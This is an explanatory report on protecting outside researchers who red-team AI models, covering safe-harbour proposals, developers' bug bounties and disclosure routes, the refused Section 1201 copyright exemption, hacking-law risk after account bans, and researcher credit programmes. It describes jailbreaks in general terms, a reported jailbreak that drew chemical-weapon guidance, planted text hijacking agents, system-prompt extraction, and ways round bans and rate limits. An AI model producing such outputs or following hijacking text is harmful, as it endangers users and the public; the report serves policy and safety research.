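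Fear of lawsuits has the least evidence behind it. The threats and suits against researchers that the paper cites come from computer security and social media. Its only court example from generative AI is OpenAI's attempt to have a copyright suit by *The New York Times* dismissed, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A newspaper suing OpenAI is in a very different position from a university group testing for bias. Researchers could still reasonably worry, since a university's lawyers may stop a project to avoid a suit, even if nobody would have filed one.

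### The legal safe harbour

An open letter accompanying the paper asked companies for two voluntary promises, which differ in what they protect and in who has to judge the researcher. The organisers reported signatures from hundreds of researchers, practitioners and advocates in their announcement, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*.

Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research within its published rules. It would treat the work as authorised under US anti-hacking law, give up related copyright claims, and waive any of its own terms that prohibited the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith.

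Nobody would have to vouch for the researcher beforehand, because protection would depend on conduct. Researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company had put in scope;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal;
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users;
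- stop testing if they came across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies.

If a dispute arose, a researcher would have to justify these actions afterwards, in court if necessary. Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that the company not be the sole judge of good faith.

A company can waive only its own civil claims. In some places, generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, and a developer's promise cannot prevent a prosecution. The paper therefore recommends that governments issue guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours. These could be established by statute or by a policy such as the US Justice Department's 2022 statement that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

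### The technical safe harbour

A company can end a research project without suing anyone, by closing the researcher's account. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research because it conflicts with the company's interests. It would also run an access programme with independent review of proposals, offer a transparent appeals process, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

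Somebody has to vouch for the researcher here, because the company must decide how to respond during the testing. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies delegate much of this vetting to universities, government bodies and nonprofits. Each organisation would approve its own researchers, receive API keys that the company could trace, and answer for any misuse. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing power and AI credits with researchers, would help choose the organisations. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

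For companies unwilling to share that power, the paper offered a fairer appeals process. It also sketched a combination of the two, which would work like this:

1. Before testing, researchers register their names, API key, affiliation, timeline and the sensitive topics on which they expect to break the usage policy.
2. When a filter flags an account, the company looks for a registration. If there isn't one, it may suspend the account as usual.
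3. If there is one, the company checks whether the account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution, whether the forbidden requests match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
4. If it still has concerns, it may suspend the account, but must give its reasons to the researcher's organisation or supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

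### Attackers who pose as researchers

A developer would worry that attackers would call themselves researchers. The paper answers this worry convincingly for the legal promise. Someone who uses a jailbreak to commit fraud has broken the rules, so the promise no longer applies and the company can still sue. The threat of a civil suit over terms of service was also unlikely to deter criminals.

Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder to defend, because suspension can stop misuse in progress. If an impostor extracts instructions for a weapon, discovering later that the registration was false won't undo the harm. Longpre and colleagues accepted that telling researchers from attackers was the main difficulty. They argued that registration, institutional backing and the option of calling a supervisor would probably rule out the vast majority of malicious users. That seems plausible,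 since few impostors could get a university to vouch for them. But a dishonest insider or someone with a stolen API key could still get through, and Longpre and colleagues had no data on how often that would happen. They called for more empirical work on this trade-off.

A developer could reduce the risk by protecting the account while still blocking individual answers. An impostor would then face the same filters as everyone else and gain only more attempts. Those attempts do help, because people often find jailbreaks by trial and error. A developer might therefore reasonably exclude the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, and handle them in a closed programme. That exclusion would not affect most research on bias, privacy or bad medical advice.

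Relying on institutions also leaves people out. Southen, whose suspension is the only one the paper describes in detail, is an independent artist and would struggle to pass a check that begins with academic affiliation. Unless a nonprofit took on independent testers and freelance journalists, the technical safe harbour would mostly protect people who already had some standing with the companies.

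### From protecting researchers to reporting flaws

Almost a year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In March 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors published a broader proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which also dealt with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explained that many researchers reported nothing, or told only one developer about a flaw that affected several.

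The proposal asked researchers to fill in a standard report that identified the system, described the flaw and how to reproduce it, and named the policy it violated. For bad outputs, they would also measure how often the output appeared, since a model that gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 attempts needs a different response from one that gives it every other time. Developers would accept reports on safety as well as security, allow anonymous submissions, and refrain from legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken the rules. This put the burden of proof on the company, whereas Anthropic and Meta had kept the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had broken the rules. A central office would pass each report to every affected company and publish it after a delay.

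Part of this now exists as a demonstration in FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in July 2026 and described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Its designers surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that researchers had to give each one different information. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI requires six answers, allows up to 30 if the researcher wants to add detail, and produces a single report for all recipients. At its release, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. The tool saves researchers time, but it can't make developers read a report or promise not to punish the sender.

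HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, launched a standard promise of legal protection for AI research on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). According to the company's guide, *Safe Harbor*, the promise covers tests of a model's behaviour, including unintended outputs and ways around its safeguards. As Longpre's group had asked, the guide advises that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith. It also says that a company may not withdraw protection retroactively.

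Each company chooses whether to adopt the new standard, and adopting it doesn't extend a bounty to more systems. The standard also applies only to legal action, so a researcher fully protected from lawsuits could still lose their account.

### What developers promised in 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both made legal promises to researchers, with gaps. In its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into vulnerabilities, and says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its guidelines. But it keeps the final decision to itself, as it did in 2024. It also excludes jailbreaks from the programme and asks people to email them instead, so it is unclear whether someone who sends one is protected. HackerOne's record of those rules shows no sign that Anthropic had adopted the AI safe harbour.

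OpenAI made a broader written commitment. In July 2024, its bounty page extended safe harbour to "model issues research" done under its policy. Its general disclosure policy, as of June 2026, contained no such promise and referred readers to the bounty page for the rules.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in its main terms to leave a good-faith researcher's account open. Both offer an appeal after a suspension. This is an improvement for Anthropic, since Longpre's group found no appeals process there in 2024. Neither company commits in those terms to an independent reviewer, a deadline or special treatment for research.

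The bounties mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. It pays for reports of attacks in which text planted by an outsider takes over a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

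In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave checked where an outsider could report a jailbreak (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks. The table combines their findings with the companies' bounty rules.

| Developer | Public bug bounty | Other route for a jailbreak | Confidentiality or response |
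| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Excludes jailbreaks | Private bounty campaigns, by application | Agreement covers all prompts and findings |
| Anthropic | Excludes jailbreaks | Email; a bounty by application; an open programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Agreement for the bounty by application, none for the open programme |
| Google | Excludes jailbreaks | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No guarantee of action |
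| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks | No specific route identified | None promised |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Excludes jailbreaks | Email | Automated reply to a report in October 2025 |

That October 2025 report, from Barton-Cooper, described a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest some developers may avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. This is speculation about motive, and a developer with too few staff to read reports would also fail to acknowledge them.

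Google has argued that bounties are a poor fit for jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Even if Google is right about how hard jailbreaks are to fix, a researcher with a dangerous one still needs somewhere to report it. Google's feedback buttons let users flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it.

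The programmes that do pay for jailbreaks also restrict what researchers can say about them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires a non-disclosure agreement, and participants need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. Such agreements have a legitimate purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak too early could help an attacker, but that purpose ends once the flaw is fixed. In traditional computer security, researchers usually waited a few months before publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep the prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix, and alert governments and other affected developers.

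Anthropic's programme for Claude Fable 5 shows that a developer can work this way. The programme opened after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to the model. Anyone may submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and tell other companies that have the same problem. But the programme pays nothing and covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

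Developers have also shown that they can vet individual users. Anthropic runs verification programmes through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. Adjusting safeguards goes further than the technical safe harbour, under which a company would only have to leave an approved researcher's account open. Both programmes serve people who use the model for their own technical work, but a similar check for people who test the model itself would address much of the worry about impostors.

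## The refused copyright exemption for AI red teaming

Unless a developer has promised not to sue, researchers have to work out what the law forbids. One American law that worries them is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 to curb digital piracy. Section 1201 makes it unlawful to circumvent technical controls on access to a copyrighted work. Some courts apply the ban even when nobody has infringed a copyright. A copyright owner can sue for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention, and wilful circumvention for profit is a crime.

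Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt legitimate uses that the ban is hindering, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research on devices that the researcher lawfully acquired, or on systems whose owner or operator has agreed to the test. It may not cover someone testing whether ChatGPT gives racist advice, because bias may not count as a security flaw and because OpenAI may not have agreed.

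In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI testing asked for a separate exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives both sides' arguments and the Register's reasons for rejecting the request.

### Who asked and who objected

The petition came from one person, Jonathan Weiss, and covered only research on bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, backed it. They also asked for the exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copies of protected works, under the heading of "AI trustworthiness research". A group of academics, several of whom had co-written the 2024 safe harbour proposal, joined them.

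These supporters described three obstacles: accounts that a company can revoke, limits on the number of requests, and safeguards that block certain questions or answers. According to them, researchers often had to bypass these obstacles and feared that doing so violated Section 1201.

Two letters helped their case, one in April 2024 from John Lynch, head of the Justice Department's computer crime section, and one in May from Senator Mark Warner. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, both stressed the value of research into whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, went further and recommended an exemption.

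The petition's opponents were the app industry trade association ACT, the two bodies behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition called Joint Creators II. No AI developer opposed it under its own name. The disc bodies pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into televisions and disc players, so a loosely worded exemption might let people break the copy protection on films. ACT and Joint Creators II thought lawmakers should settle the rules for AI testing.

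Joint Creators II also argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service. Its representative said at the hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations". The Register largely agreed.

### Why the Register refused

The Register first narrowed the request to generative AI that companies run as an online service, since all the evidence of obstacles concerned such services. The supporters' draft was flawed for these services because it required the owner's or operator's permission for tests on someone else's computer system. That excluded banned researchers and left only researchers who didn't need an exemption because they already had permission.

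She thought copyright probably protected at least some of the software around a model, and that testing it was probably fair use and so not infringement. But she refused the exemption because she thought Section 1201 was not what was stopping the researchers, and that it probably did not apply to their work at all.

The supporters had to show that they could do their research lawfully if Section 1201 did not apply. But a company can close an account, retire a model or stop returning log-probabilities regardless of Section 1201. The Register used the supporters' own evidence against them, quoting the safe harbour paper's statement that legal protection would not prevent suspensions.

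Whether Section 1201 applies depends on two definitions. A measure controls access to a work if, in its ordinary operation, a person must supply information or carry out a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A password is the standard example. Circumvention means decrypting the work, or bypassing, disabling or impairing the measure, without that authority. The Register applied both definitions to each obstacle.

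| Obstacle | How researchers get round it | Does it control access to a work? | Is that circumvention? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login | Open a new account or borrow a colleague's | Yes | No, if the login details are valid |
| Rate limit | Wait longer between requests, or send them from different internet addresses | No | Probably not |
| Safeguards | Write a jailbreak prompt, or train the model further | No | Probably not |

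On logins, the Register relied on earlier court decisions. Most district courts that had considered the question held that using a valid password is not circumvention, even if the user had no right to use it. Breaking into the login system would be different, but nobody had proposed that. The Register also noted that OpenAI's documentation shows customers how to avoid rate-limit errors by waiting longer after each failed request, which is closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it.

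Safeguards were the central issue for red teaming. The Register reasoned that a filter does not work like a lock, because a nearly unlimited variety of prompts can pass through it without a key. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the filter's purpose, but she saw no evidence that the system processes it differently from any other prompt. Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards. Because this sometimes happens by accident, when a customer trains the model on harmless data, she doubted that safety training was an effective access control.

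She also found little evidence that Section 1201 had deterred anyone. Gelei Deng and colleagues tested jailbreaks on several chatbots for their paper *MasterKey*. They limited their work on Baidu's Ernie partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts, and did not mention fear of a copyright claim. Reid Southen opened two more accounts after Midjourney banned him, and finished the project before losing those too. The Register saw no sign that Midjourney had threatened him under Section 1201 over the new accounts. Other teams had published jailbreak studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without reporting any trouble.

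One objection to this part of the reasoning is that a researcher who gives up leaves no study to cite. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that supporters could show deterrence without a threatening letter, but it gave weight to the lack of examples because a claim under Section 1201 looked so weak to begin with. The Register also worried, sensibly, that an exemption might imply that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law. If a jailbreak prompt is not circumvention, hobbyists and journalists may write one too, but an exemption for good-faith research might have made them look like offenders.

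The Librarian accepted the Register's advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

### Questions the refusal left open

The Copyright Office refused the exemption on legal grounds. Suzy Wilson, its general counsel, said of the proposal that "it simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register still called the research valuable and suggested that Congress might wish to act.

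The refusal did not make jailbreaking lawful. The Register was deciding whether to grant an exemption, and a court hearing a lawsuit could read the statute differently. She left open whether copyright protects AI models, and whether people who use a model through an online service gain access to it in the legal sense. Her conclusions covered only the techniques that the exemption's supporters had described.

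NTIA agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits, but thought that a jailbreak that makes a model reveal its system prompt probably did break Section 1201. This example is harder to dismiss than a jailbreak that makes a model write a phishing email, because the developer had already written the system prompt and trained the model to withhold it. If copyright protects the prompt, that training looks more like a lock on a work. The Register replied only that jailbreaking, as the supporters had described it, was unlikely to break Section 1201. A researcher who wants to extract a system prompt therefore has less reassurance than one who wants to test for bias.

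NTIA also asked the Register to read the existing security exemption as covering some AI research, arguing that a biased or infringing output might itself be a security flaw. She declined. Nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption, and she doubted that the evidence would have supported doing so. The exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, which would still have excluded most of the researchers.

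A better-documented petition could still face difficulty, because the Register said she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption meant mainly for use on other people's servers. Past exemptions assumed that the user had lawfully obtained the device or the work. She would also have wanted to consider the AI company's computing cost for each answer, the risk of abuse and the effect on free services.

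### A new account after a ban

A test can create legal trouble in three ways, only one of which involves Section 1201. Suppose a company bans a researcher for asking its chatbot for hundreds of phishing emails and tells her in writing not to return. She opens and pays for a second account, using a different email address and credit card, and finishes the study.

A researcher who opens another account after a ban is probably safe under Section 1201. Her new password is valid, and both the Register and NTIA thought that opening another account was not circumvention.

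The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is more of a danger to her. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Breaking it can be a crime, and a company can sue if it has lost at least $5,000, which can include the cost of investigating what happened.

The Supreme Court narrowed this law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain. By that reasoning, a customer with an open account probably does not break the law by typing a forbidden request.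 A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal district court had concluded that academics who planned to create fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination would not violate the law by breaking the sites' terms of service.

The written ban weakens her position, because it concerns whether she may access the service at all. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook had sent a company a letter telling it to stop collecting data from the site and had blocked its internet address, but the company switched to other addresses and carried on. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the company had acted without authorisation from the time it received the letter. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court did not settle whether a written rule can close off access to a computer or only a technical barrier can. The researcher could argue that a service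 that lets anyone sign up has not closed off access, but she might have to do so in court.

Criminal charges are less likely than a lawsuit, because the Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 against charging people for good-faith security research. But the policy takes its definition of such research from the Copyright Office's security exemption, so it is equally unclear whether it covers research on bias and other harms outside security. Under the policy, prosecutors will also treat people as unauthorised once they have received and understood a clear written order to stay away. The policy does not bind companies or state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws.

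Her breach of contract is much easier to prove if the company's terms, like Anthropic's, forbid a new account after a ban. But the company would normally have to show what the breach cost it, and she paid for her requests. A larger claim would have to rest on the harm her findings did. The social network X made a similar claim when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site and published critical reports. X said it had lost tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

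The exemption would have removed the smallest of this researcher's three risks. The company could still have sued her over the contract or under the hacking law, and it could have closed the second account too.

### How often anyone gets sued

There is very little public record of legal action against people who test AI models. In 2024, a coalition gave the Copyright Office no examples of a threatened Section 1201 claim, though it had every reason to provide one. The closest it came was citing OpenAI's hacking allegation against *The New York Times*, but the Register checked the court filing and found no clear link to Section 1201.

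Social media companies have a longer record of acting against outside researchers. X's suit is one example. In another, Facebook sent a warning letter in 2020 to New York University researchers who were collecting its political advertisements through a browser extension, and disabled their accounts the following year. AI companies have some of the same motives, but they have also invited outside testing in ways that social networks often did not, so these cases are at best a rough guide to how AI companies will treat researchers.

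Section 1201 could deter research even if few lawsuits are filed, since companies can also send threats privately. NTIA gave more weight than the Register did to academics who said the law deterred them separately from the fear of losing an account. It noted that the penalty for breaking a contract may be lighter than the penalty for breaking the statute. Still, the academics described a general fear, and nobody named a study that Section 1201 had stopped. The documented harm to AI researchers consists almost entirely of suspended accounts.

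### The next round and other legal changes

The next review of exemption requests is already under way. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Copyright Office announced that it had grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). That summary gives the subject of only one class, software repair, so it is unclear whether AI research is among the ten. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will need fresh evidence. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030.

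Supporters of a new AI exemption would have a stronger case if they could name studies that researchers had dropped because of Section 1201, and explain which copyrighted work each safeguard protects. Extracting system prompts is probably the best place to start, since NTIA has already accepted that argument. Even if a petition succeeded, the Librarian could exempt only the act of circumvention, not the separate offence of distributing tools for it, so the exemption would not protect a researcher who published jailbreaking software.

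Congress could do more by amending the hacking law to protect good-faith testing and by making contract terms that forbid such testing unenforceable. The second step has a precedent in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids standard terms that stop customers from posting honest reviews. Neither change would require a company to keep a researcher's account open unless Congress expressly said so.

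Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates a similar problem because it makes unauthorised access a crime and contains no defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. If the defence defined vulnerabilities only as weaknesses that let an attacker into a system, it would do little for someone who tests a chatbot for racist answers or bad medical advice.

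## Researcher access programmes: from free credits to permitted use

Even when no law or contract forbids a study, someone has to pay for the model's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give some researchers free or discounted access, either as API credits, which pay for requests sent through the API, or as seats, which are accounts in a product such as ChatGPT. These programmes grew quickly in 2026, but most of the growth was for scientists who use AI in their own work, such as chemists and mathematicians, with much less for people who study the models themselves.

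### What the three companies offer

OpenAI gives API credits for research on the responsible deployment of AI, its risks and its effects on society, and says it especially wants to support researchers with little money or institutional backing. Anthropic gives credits for work on AI safety and alignment topics it considers high priority. Google names some preferred topics but accepts applications from any scientific field.

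The details below come from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*; Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and the terms of its seat offer, *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026); and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, *Application guidelines* and *Gemini for Science*. EconoTimes' *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program* (2026) gives the length of the Antigravity offer.

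| Programme | What it provides | Who may apply | Duration | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Researchers at academic or other research organisations, and nonprofits doing research | 12 months | Four times a year, then 4 to 6 weeks for payment |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (OpenAI) | Free seats for the applicant and up to four colleagues | Researchers at selected universities that do a lot of research | Not stated | Not stated |
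| External Researcher Access Program (Anthropic) | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | Not stated | First Monday of each month |
| Claude Team plan for scientists (Anthropic) | 1 to 25 seats, free or $15 a month each for five times the usage | Heads of research groups in science, mathematics, computing and engineering | 12 months | Usually within seven business days |
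| Gemini Academic Program (Google) | API credits and higher rate limits, amount not stated | Researchers at academic institutions | Not stated | Monthly |
| Google Cloud research credits | Up to $1,000 a year for PhD students, or one award of up to $5,000 for faculty and postdocs | Academics, but not master's students | Not stated | 6 to 8 weeks |
| Antigravity for scientists (Google) | The highest usage tier of Google's platform for AI agents, for 10,000 people | Scientists and researchers | 6 months | By eligibility and capacity |

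A grant of $1,000 pays for few test runs on a model that reasons at length. Google now charges $20 per million tokens of output from Gemini 4 Carbon. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the model writes 1,000 tokens for each. The output from one run costs $200, so the grant would pay for nearly five runs. If the model writes 5,000 tokens per question, the grant won't quite cover one. That is too little for anyone who needs many runs to measure a reasoning model's confidence.

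OpenAI's programme is also slow. Someone who applies in early July has to wait for the September review, and the credits may not arrive until November. That wait is longer than the three months' notice OpenAI gave before retiring GPT-4o. The credits expire after a year, and OpenAI won't extend them or move them to another university, so a postdoc who changes jobs has to apply again. Anthropic decides faster, but it sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to applicants it turns down.

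Neither programme relaxes the usage policy. Anthropic applies its normal enforcement to grant holders whose prompts break the rules too often, and OpenAI directs suspended researchers to its ordinary appeals process. Anthropic will consider an exemption for someone who already works closely with one of its employees, but the employee has to request it. It suggests that other jailbreak researchers apply to its jailbreak bounty instead. Its credits don't cover unreleased models or fine-tuning. A successful applicant therefore gets the same access as a paying customer, free of charge.

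### More support for using AI than for studying it

In August 2026, Anthropic opened 10,000 seats to scientists and, through a separate programme called AI for Science, offered up to $50,000 in credits per project, 50 times its usual grant for safety research. OpenAI plans to give seats to 100,000 researchers through 2027, as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science. Colleagues whom a researcher invites count towards the 100,000, so there could be as few as 20,000 successful applicants.

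In October 2026, Google similarly offered up to 200 European researchers access to its most advanced models and $3 million in computing credits, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026). If all 200 shared the credits equally, each would get $15,000.

Some of this support could still help people who study the models. *Claude Team plan for scientists*, Anthropic's help page for the seat offer, says each free seat comes with $20 a month in API credits, up to $500 a month for the group. A computer science lab with 25 free seats would get $6,000 in API credits over a year, six times the standard safety grant. Anthropic screens these applicants by field rather than by topic, so the lab could presumably spend the credits on testing Claude. A political scientist who wants to test Claude for bias probably wouldn't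 qualify, because the list of eligible fields doesn't mention the social sciences.

### What ten programmes leave out

Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between winning credits or seats and having the university's clearance to use them. For *After the Award*, Lavinda saved the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that were still open, served academics or nonprofits, and explicitly offered advanced AI models or computing power for AI. Anthropic ran four of the ten and OpenAI two. The others were the NAIRR Pilot, an American public programme, and three schemes run by universities or a consortium. The Gemini Academic Program wasn't among the 15.

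Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements, meaning steps that the terms demanded without listing them as eligibility rules and that a researcher couldn't complete alone. To look for these and other features, Lavinda wrote coding rules, tried them on three programmes, revised them once and then made no further changes. Two passes applied the rules to all ten programmes. Each pass was done with the help of an AI model and without access to the other's results.

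The first hypothesis failed because each pass yielded only three hidden requirements in total. The passes also showed that nine of the ten programmes stated at least one eligibility rule, while many left out what happens after the award. The last two columns of the table refer to the detailed categories behind each count. The final column gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

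| Item | First pass | Second pass | Programmes coded identically | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmes that don't state a duration | 6 | 6 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Programmes that report no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 | 7 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Programmes that don't say who is liable | 5 | 7 | 6 of 10 | 0.36 |
| Programmes with no clear route from award to use | 8 | 9 | 5 of 10 | 0.28 |
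| Hidden requirements in all ten programmes | 3 | 3 | 8 of 10 | 0.41 |
| Eligibility rules in all ten programmes | 54 | 37 | 3 of 10 | 0.23 |

The missing access durations are the firmest result, and anyone can check them against the terms. The finding that institutions must take further action before researchers can use an award is much weaker. In the first pass, one programme definitely required such action, one possibly did, and six were unclear. The second pass found no definite cases, five possible ones and four unclear ones. The total of eight or nine therefore consists mostly of programmes whose terms don't establish whether further action is needed. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable because a developer can't list every university's rules, but it could easily state how long access lasts.

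Agreement between the passes is weaker evidence than agreement between two people working separately, because AI models can share blind spots. Lavinda turned to the missing information after the first hypothesis failed, so the pattern needs testing on a new set of programmes.

### A request with no answer after 18 days

The second half of *After the Award* follows one request that Lavinda made at an unnamed American university. Lavinda had received a 25-seat workspace for a research group that included students. The university required staff to contact its IT office before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked the office whether the group could use the workspace with scientific literature, public datasets and other unrestricted information, and what approval it would need. The system created a ticket automatically, but after 18 days nobody had answered, asked for documents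 or named anyone who could decide. The university still hadn't replied when Lavinda published the study.

The case shows that a researcher can follow the published rules and still not find out whether the work is allowed. It doesn't show that the university refused, or how often this happens. Lavinda was both the author and the applicant, and the date of the request comes only from Lavinda's account because the saved screenshots don't show it.

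Other universities handled the same offer quickly. Anthropic opened the plan on 27 August, and by 1 September the engineering IT office at the University of Maryland had published a guide, *Claude Team for Scientists*. It gives a contact address and explains which data researchers may put into Claude. Export-controlled material and payment card details, for example, are excluded. The IT office at the University of Rhode Island also pointed its researchers to the offer. These offices may be unusually well organised, so they don't show how common Lavinda's difficulty is either, but they show that a university can deal with the matter in days.

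A group can lose part of its award through delay. Anthropic's 12 months start at sign-up, and the company may deactivate an account after 90 days without use. A lab that signed up and then waited three months for permission could lose its seats before starting. Requests that Claude refuses don't count as use, which would matter to a group that mainly tests refusals.

Lavinda's case involved scientists using AI as a tool, but a policy that covers free products would probably also apply to a safety researcher with free API credits. That researcher might face a harder review because the research plan would include asking the model for harmful material.

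### Who chooses the research

Complaints that companies favour research they like predate the current programmes. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed the access arrangements at OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. They worked for AWO, a data rights agency, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. They interviewed researchers and read company documents, mostly in March and April 2024, and updated parts of the report that August.

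They found that developers controlled who got access, and could therefore favour projects that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They also thought the selection processes might be too understaffed and opaque to earn trust. The cost of thorough research kept out people without funding. They asked developers to subsidise API access and speed up researchers' appeals, and asked policymakers to create an access programme with an independent body as intermediary.

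Since then, free access has become much more common, and some programmes grant it within days. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose safety projects according to their own priorities. Anthropic can reject an application for any reason and doesn't explain its decisions, and Google can withdraw credits at its discretion. The OpenAI and Anthropic credit programmes still don't give researchers who lose an account a faster way to appeal.

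A company could use this discretion to turn away unwelcome research, but that doesn't show that any company has. OpenAI's list of interests includes ways to misuse its API and whether its models treat different groups fairly, and research on either could produce embarrassing findings. Subjects outside a company's list are probably at greater risk of neglect. Anthropic's credits, for instance, don't help someone study whether Claude reproduces copyrighted books, unless Anthropic counts that as a high-priority safety topic. Because rejected applicants get no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a company chooses fairly among applications on the subjects it lists.

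Researchers also come to depend on the company. They can spend OpenAI's or Anthropic's credits only on that company's models, and when the credits run out they have to ask the same company for more. Someone who has just published a damaging result may reasonably worry that it will hurt their next application. Anthropic renews free seats automatically at the current price unless the lab cancels. At the regular price of $20 a month each, 25 seats would cost $6,000 in the second year.

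In three of the ten programmes in Lavinda's study, a university or consortium gives out the credits, which partly addresses these concerns. One of the three, a University of Toronto award of Claude API credits, was the only programme found in both passes to have a clear route from award to use, and one of two found in both to have some measure of results. A university that makes the award itself may be able to settle permission at the same time. Other universities could try this model, although it rests on one programme and Toronto still depends on a supply of Claude credits.

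### The developers' reasons for selecting

Developers have practical reasons to be selective. Free credits attract people who want to run a business on them, so OpenAI checks that applicants and their institutions are genuine. Anthropic says it limits its programme to safety topics and gives no individual explanations because it could not otherwise sustain a free service with so many applicants. A developer may also know which safety questions are urgent, and it can choose what to support, like any other funder.

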